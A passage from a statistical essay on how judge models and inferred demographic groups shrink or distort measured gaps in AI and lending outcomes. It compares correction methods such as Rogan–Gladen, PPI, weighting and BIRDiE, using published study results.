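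The measured factors, 0.66 and 0.37, lie between the values predicted by the two simple assumptions about the judge. The factor would be 1 if the judge were calibrated within each group, and D if its error rates were the same in every group. D is roughly 0.2 to 0.3, by the same division of uncorrected by corrected factors.

Averaging was more sensitive than thresholding, as expected from the algebra. Of the 684 gaps between languages, 126 were statistically significant by the annotators' labels. Calibrated averages detected 58% of these, compared with 49% for matched thresholds, even though averaging shrank the gaps more.

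For manifestos and news, 9 of the 19 gaps were significant by the annotators' labels. Calibrated averages detected 8 of these and matched thresholds detected 7, but calibrated averages also found significant gaps in 5 of the other 10 cases. Some of those 5 may be real gaps too small for the annotators' sample to confirm. Any false alarms probably come from judge errors that differ between groups, which the intervals don't reflect because they cover only sampling error.

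### Labels from every group

The corrections that use each group's own labels did best on the languages. For each method, the table gives the average size of the error in a gap, in percentage points, and the share of the 126 clear language gaps that the method detected. Yeste and Rosso report no attenuation factors for the last three methods. The annotators' gaps contain sampling noise, which would make an accurate estimate from other documents look shrunken.

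| Method | Error, manifestos against news | Error, languages | Clear language gaps detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched thresholds | 0.62 | 1.29 | 49% |
| Calibrated averages | 0.98 | 1.41 | 58% |
| Rogan–Gladen, pooled error rates | 3.69 | 3.02 | 37% |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates by group | 1.71 | 3.43 | 10% |
| Division by the validation slope | 0.74 | 1.54 | 50% |
| Human labels alone | 0.98 | 1.34 | 74% |
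| PPI, calibrated scores | 0.76 | 0.94 | 86% |
| Recalibration in each group | 0.74 | 0.90 | 86% |

Measuring the error rates separately in each group removed Rogan–Gladen's bias for manifestos and news, with an attenuation factor of 0.97. But as the earlier margins suggest, the estimates became too noisy to use, and the method detected none of the 9 significant gaps between the two. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a judge checked whether items that language models recommended existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the estimate of the judge's specificity used only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

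Dividing by the slope worked on average, raising the factor for languages from 0.58 to 0.90. It reduced the average error in the 126 clear gaps from 2.25 to 1.83 points, but it magnified the noise in small gaps, so the error over all gaps rose. When Yeste and Rosso divided the gaps between manifestos and news by the slope for languages instead, they inflated those gaps by almost half.

PPI and per-group recalibration had about 30% less error on language gaps than the human labels alone, a larger gain than the limit on a judge's savings would suggest. With matched thresholds, the classifier's average F1 is about 0.34. For a value with a base rate of 3%, this implies a squared correlation with the human labels of about 0.1, so the classifier should save only about a tenth of the labels. But that calculation treats sentences as independent, while whole documents differ in the values they stress.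 The classifier may be much better at recognising which documents stress a value than at labelling single sentences.

The 86% detection rate required all 523 validation documents, or about 58 per language. With 200 documents, about 22 per language, PPI and matched thresholds had the same error over all language gaps, but PPI detected 60% of the clear gaps and matched thresholds detected 51%. With 50 documents, about 6 per language, PPI did worse. The slope for languages stayed near 0.6 even with 25 documents in total, so dividing by it remains possible when labels are very scarce.

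The 22 documents contain over 600 sentences, but sentences from the same document tend to appeal to the same values, so together they carry less information than 600 independent sentences would. The same is true of a chatbot's answers within one conversation or to reworded versions of one request.

### Language models as the judge

Yeste and Rosso also counted values with Gemma-2-9B, the best of four language models that fit on their small graphics card. When prompted with labelled examples, it found 86% too many value mentions, or 61% too many when a first step filtered out sentences with no value. When fine-tuned on the training labels, it found 54% too few. No correction brought its gaps as close to the annotators' gaps as the classifier's plain counts did.

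The reversed gap for "stimulation", described earlier, is another sign that the model's errors were unequal. Each set of labels came from a single run, although the reversal also appeared in the validation documents and without the filter. Gemma-2-9B dates from 2024 and is far smaller than today's leading models, so its counts are weak evidence of what theirs would be.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 18 language models on many more comparisons. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as detecting a writer's stance or a text's tone, and split the texts into two groups in 2,361 ways, including by the author's sex. For each split, they compared the gap in the model's hard labels with the gap in human labels.

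The gaps from GPT-4o, the most accurate model, were off by 41% on average, even counting only cases where its labels and the human labels both gave a significant gap in the same direction. Only 2.7% of its gaps were within 10% of the human gap. These figures do not show whether the gaps shrank or grew. They also leave out gaps that shrank too much to remain significant, and GPT-4o missed 32% of the gaps that were significant in the human labels.

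GPT-4o's labels also gave a significant gap in 26% of the comparisons where the human labels did not, compared with 8% for labels assigned at random. Errors in random labels are unrelated to group, so the difference suggests that GPT-4o's errors were related to group. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, which probably made the task easier for the models.

For 68% of the significant gaps, at least one combination of judge model and prompt gave a significant gap in the opposite direction. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

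### No such test yet for groups of users

People wrote nearly all the texts in these two studies. In Yeste and Rosso's data, a different team also annotated each language, so gaps between languages reflect differences between the teams as well as between the texts. The French and English teams found a value in 30% of sentences, and the Hebrew team in 86%. A correction that uses each language's own labels reproduces the habits of that language's team along with any real difference. Comparing manifestos with news avoids this problem, because the result is nearly the same within each language, but the test set contains only 56 manifestos.

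No published study appears to have compared hard and soft gaps between demographic groups in AI outputs, with human labels as the reference. Mathematics alone can't determine how much the two gaps usually differ. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that the gap in a classifier's decisions and the gap in its average probabilities can differ by almost 100 points, and that either can be larger. For instance, if every answer in one group scores 0.51 and every answer in the other scores 0.49, the hard gap at a threshold of 0.5 is 100 points and the soft gap is 2.

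Several studies come close to measuring how much gaps shrink. Fiedler had correct answers for judged AI outputs, but compared models rather than groups and used hard labels. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* measured differences in refusals for 44 pairs of identities, and a second judge found a difference in the same direction for 42 of them. It used human labels to check agreement on single answers, not the size of the gaps.

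*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also checked its judge's labels against human ones. The judge scored about 98% on full refusals but about 54% on partial ones. If one group gets more partial refusals, the measured gap could be far from the true one. The study compared only hard labels, not soft scores.

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that human ratings on a graded bias scale covered a narrower range than the judge's. Human ratings were higher than the judge's where the judge's scores were low, and slightly lower where the judge's scores were high. A judge like this would tend to exaggerate a gap in mean severity, but the paper did not compare gaps between groups.

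### Planting a gap of known size

When labelled data from real groups are scarce, an evaluator can create a gap of known size and check how much of it the evaluation recovers. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of hiring, lending and triage decisions found no significant differences between groups, so they needed to show that it could have detected one. They added disparities of four sizes to the triage rankings and repeated the analysis.

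| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

A straight line through zero, fitted to the recovered disparities against the planted ones, has a slope of 0.91, so the audit's analysis recovered most of the planted effect. But it could not distinguish the two smallest planted disparities from zero, and those are closest in size to the effects in dispute. The audit did not use a judge model, so the 0.91 reflects only the shrinkage caused by the statistical analysis.

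An evaluator can also plant the disparity in the model being evaluated. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) trained a hate-speech classifier on data with deliberately flipped labels for comments targeting marginalised groups, then tested how many queries different auditing methods needed to measure the resulting difference in accuracy.

To measure a judge's attenuation factor, an evaluator could create known gaps by resampling answers that already have human labels. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes a similar test, standard in research on counting with classifiers, that draws samples with base rates of 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% from one labelled collection.

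If both groups in that test come from the same pool, the judge has equal error rates for them and the measured factor equals J by design. *Quantification using Permutation-Invariant Networks based on Histograms* (2024) notes that the procedure tries to keep the distribution of texts within each class constant. González and colleagues found that many methods that pass this test fail when the data change in other ways.

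The evaluator should therefore sample each group's answers from that group's own labelled answers. The evaluator could keep the base rate at 6% for the B names, set it to 6%, 10%, 14% and 22% in turn for the A names, and run the judge on each sample. The even and uneven judges from the comparison of corrections would give these average gaps, in percentage points.

| Planted gap | Hard gap, even judge | Soft gap, even judge | Hard gap, uneven judge |
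|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| 16 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 9.5 |

For the even judge, the slope is 0.45 with hard labels and 0.27 with soft scores, equal to J and D respectively. For the uneven judge, the slope is 0.42 and the intercept is 2.8 points, which is the gap measured when the true gap is zero. The evaluator should therefore fit a line with an intercept, subtract the intercept from the measured gap and divide the result by the slope. For the uneven judge's measured gap of 6.2 points, this gives a corrected gap of about 8 points. A line forced through zero would have a slope of 0.65 and give 9.5 points.

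Resampling the same labelled answers many times does not add information about the judge. This correction is another form of Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates, and it has the same wide margins. A random sample of 300 answers to A names contains about 42 condescending ones, so the slope for hard labels has a margin of about ±0.15. Reducing the margin to ±0.05 takes about 400 condescending answers.

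To get that many, an evaluator could instruct the assistant to write condescending answers to ordinary requests, and have human readers confirm the labels. But these planted answers may be more blatantly condescending than the ones users normally meet. Suppose a judge catches 80% of the planted answers but only 50% of the natural ones, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers. It would appear to preserve 75% of the gap but would actually preserve only 45%. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the judge's sensitivity on the planted answers with its sensitivity on the natural condescending answers in the labelled sample.

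## When the group also has to be inferred

In the example of the two sets of names, the evaluator chose the name on each request, so they knew each answer's group. Logs of real conversations rarely record a user's race or sex. An evaluator who guesses these from a name or an address will put some users in the wrong group, even if every label of the assistant's behaviour is right.

Lenders faced this problem first. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains that American car lenders must show that they don't discriminate by race, but may not ask applicants their race. The usual workaround is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, or BISG. It combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood, and assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. Suppose a surname is twice as common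 among Black people as among white people, and a neighbourhood is 30% Black and 70% white. A resident with that surname is Black with probability (0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.46, so a threshold of 0.5 would label this person white.

### A threshold on the group

A misjudged answer stays in its group and changes that group's rate. A misplaced user carries a correct label into the other group, so the formulas for the judge's errors no longer apply. Suppose that behaviour depends on a user's true group, and that the name adds nothing further. Each guessed group is then a mixture of the two true ones, and

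gap between guessed groups = (share of A guesses that are right + share of B guesses that are right − 1) × true gap.

*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) proves this for people living in the same place. The shrinkage occurs even if the evaluator knows the exact probability of each group for every name.

The factor resembles Youden's J, but it depends on the sizes of the groups. Suppose the guess is right for 90% of the users in each group. If the groups are the same size, 90% of the guesses of each kind are right and the factor is 0.8. If group A makes up only 10% of users, half of the A guesses are wrong, because the 10% of group B wrongly placed in A are as many people as the 90% of group A correctly placed there. The factor falls to 0.49, and a true gap of 8 points appears as 3.9.

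If the judge also makes errors, and its error rates are the same in both guessed groups, the two factors multiply. With a J of 0.45 as well, the 8-point gap would shrink to 1.8 points.

### Two neighbourhoods

Chen and colleagues compare two ways of estimating a gap from group probabilities. The *thresholded estimator* assigns a person to a group if their probability of belonging to it is high enough, and leaves out everyone else. The *weighted estimator* counts everyone in both groups, in proportion to the probabilities. An applicant with a 70% chance of belonging to group A counts as 0.7 of a person in A's approval rate and 0.3 of a person in B's.

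In their example, 100 people live in a rich neighbourhood and 100 in a poor one. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and group B makes up the rest. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. It therefore approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a true gap of 40 points.

An evaluator who knows only the addresses and applies a threshold of 0.5 assigns the whole rich neighbourhood to A and the whole poor one to B, so the estimated gap is 100 points. With weighting, A's approval rate is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 0% = 70% and B's is 30%, so the estimated gap is 40 points.

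Weighting works here because neighbours get the same decision whatever their group. Chen and colleagues prove that the weighted estimator has a single source of bias. With Y for the outcome, G for the true group and Z for the proxy (the name or address), the error in group A's estimated rate in a large sample is

−E[Cov(1[G = A], Y | Z)] / P(G = A),

where 1[G = A] is 1 for members of A and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is positive if members of A are approved more often than members of B with the same proxy. Weighting then credits part of A's advantage to B and understates the gap. The condition for no bias mirrors within-group calibration: it holds if the group probabilities are calibrated separately among approved and rejected applicants.

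Weighting can also overstate a gap. In another of their examples, the lender approves 70% of group A and 80% of group B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one. Group A still has the higher approval rate overall, by 10 points, because more of its members live in the rich neighbourhood. Thresholding estimates this gap at 46 points, and weighting estimates it at 18.

Chen and colleagues then tested both estimators on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Mortgage lenders do record race, so the true gaps were known. The proxy was the racial make-up of the applicant's census tract, which is about the size of a neighbourhood. Thresholding overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them.

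Thresholding overstated the gap mainly because it estimated approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants from tracts where their group was a large majority. Members of each group were approved less often in those tracts than elsewhere. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. Weighting understated the gap because most people lived in tracts where white applicants were approved more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

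The pattern differed for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who more often lived in mixed areas. Thresholding could overstate or understate their gap with white applicants, and weighting understated it only slightly.

### Party registration in North Carolina

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, found that thresholding has the opposite effect on another outcome. They used several tools, including three language models, to infer the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters who had also reported it themselves. Among these voters, 73.3% of Black people and 20.4% of white people were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points.

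Assigning voters to their most likely race understated the gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool. Weighting voters by their race probabilities understated it by 58% to 81%. A third method, BIRDiE, came within 3 points of the true gap. The table gives the estimated gaps, in percentage points, for BISG probabilities based on different information.

| Information used | Likeliest race | Weighting | BIRDiE |
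|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 19.5 | 10.3 | 55.8 |
| Surname and county | 23.1 | 16.2 | 54.1 |
| Surname and census tract | 28.9 | 22.2 | 54.9 |

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), which relies on a different assumption from weighting. Weighting assumes that Black and white voters called Smith in the same area are equally likely to be Democrats. BIRDiE assumes that white voters called Smith and white voters called Thomas in the same area are equally likely to be Democrats. BIRDiE's assumption is far more plausible for party registration.

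Under that assumption, the share of Democrats among people with a given surname is a weighted average of the racial groups' rates, with weights from BISG. There are thousands of surnames and only a few unknown rates, so we can solve for the rates.

BIRDiE starts with a guess at the rates and uses each voter's party to update the probability of each race. Suppose a voter's name and address give equal chances of being Black or white, and the current rates are 73% Democrats among Black voters and 20% among white voters. If the voter is a Democrat, the chance of being Black rises to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.20) = 78%. If not, it falls to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.80) = 25%. BIRDiE then recalculates the rates with the new probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the rates stop changing.

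In McCartan and colleagues' own test on a million North Carolina voters, the true gap was 54.6 points. Weighting estimated it at 24.1 points, thresholding at 32.5, and two versions of BIRDiE at 47.9 and 48.5.

BIRDiE is sensitive to how it treats geography. The estimates in the table use one set of rates for the whole state. When Pipal and colleagues let the rates vary by county, the error grew to as much as 12 points with surname-only probabilities, but stayed below 2.5 points with census tracts. The versions of the model also disagreed most where the errors were largest, and an evaluator can check for such disagreement without knowing anyone's true group.

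### Does the outcome follow the proxy or the group?

Thresholding overstated the gaps in mortgage approval and understated the gap in party registration because the outcomes relate to the proxies differently. Mortgage approval rates varied with the neighbourhood, which was the proxy, even within a racial group, whereas party registration followed race itself. Among voters of the same race and county, Pipal and colleagues detected no relation between how typical a surname was of Black Americans and whether the voter registered as a Democrat, though they describe this as a limited test.

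Suppose the lender now approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B in both neighbourhoods. The true gap is still 40 points, but approval rates are 58% in the rich neighbourhood and 42% in the poor one. The table adds a simple method related to BIRDiE. This method draws a straight line through the two neighbourhoods' approval rates and extends it to neighbourhoods made up entirely of A or entirely of B.

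| Estimated gap, in points | Approval follows the neighbourhood | Approval follows the group | Group B favoured among neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Thresholding | 100 | 16 | 46 |
| Weighting | 40 | 6 | 18 |
| Extending the line | 250 | 40 | 115 |

Weighting gives the correct gap in the first column, and extending the line does so in the second. Thresholding is wrong in every column, and the direction of its error changes between columns. McCartan and colleagues prove that, within an area, weighting and a least-squares version of their method agree only if the probabilities identify everyone's group perfectly or weighting finds no gap.

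*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) is a useful check because it also studies North Carolina voters, but with an outcome tied to place. The researchers assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. When the researchers replaced each premium with the average for the voter's racial group, so that the outcome depended on race alone, thresholded labels reduced the estimated gap to $1.71. With the original premiums, the same labels increased it to $3.42.

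BIRDiE can overstate gaps for the same reason. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) applied it without geography in the outcome model. The paper reports that BIRDiE was the most accurate of the main methods compared on party registration, but that it overstated gaps in turnout and in living in a richer area, which vary from place to place.

The right assumption depends on what the chatbot responds to. If it treats users differently only because of their names, and the evaluator infers the group from those same names, weighting gives the right gap. BIRDiE's assumption then fails, as McCartan and colleagues warn it does whenever discrimination is based on names. If the chatbot never sees the name but responds to dialect, users with the same name can get different answers because they belong to different groups, and weighting understates the gap.

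A real assistant may do both. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) shows when the true gap lies between the two kinds of estimate. The evaluator needs a small sample of users whose group is known. From this sample, the evaluator calculates the average covariance between outcome and group among users with the same group probability, and the average covariance between outcome and group probability among users in the same group. If both have the same sign, the true gap lies between the weighted estimate and the slope of a regression of the outcome on the group probability. In the last column of the table the signs differ, and the range from 18 to 115 does not include the true gap of 10.

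### Names that a model declines to label

An evaluator might ask a language model to infer the group, but some models leave many people out. In Pipal and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from 2025, labelled only half of the voters who reported one of the four main racial categories. It refused to label about 21% and answered "Unknown" for about 29%. Its labels were right 89.3% of the time, the highest figure for any tool, but this apparent advantage came from skipping the difficult names. Pyethnicity, a classifier trained on voter files, was right for 90.0% of the voters Haiku labelled, and for 94.1% of the half that pyethnicity was most confident about.

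Leaving some names unlabelled biases the estimated gap if the people left out differ from the rest of their group. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels gave a gap of 10.3 years. Pipal and colleagues separated the sources of this error by recalculating the gap with self-reported race for only the voters Haiku had labelled. That gap was 8.7 years, so missing labels caused about 4.4 of the 6 years of error and wrong labels caused the rest.

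The "Unknown" answers caused most of the error. Black voters who received this answer were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters. Those Haiku refused to classify were younger than average, at 47.5. Distinctive first names may be more common among younger people, but the study could not establish the cause. Reweighting the labelled voters to the right racial mix would not help, because the selection happens within each race.

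Filling in the missing labels with pyethnicity's brought the estimated age gap to 4.2 years, almost exactly right. But it made the estimate of the party registration gap worse, moving it from 33.8 points with Haiku alone to 26.7, because pyethnicity's labels added more errors.

Small changes to the request also changed which people Haiku left unlabelled. In a test on 2,000 voters, adding the county of residence to the request cut the share that Haiku labelled from 54% to 31%. An evaluator who infers groups this way should therefore report the share of users left unlabelled and check, on a sample with known groups, whether the assistant treated those users differently.
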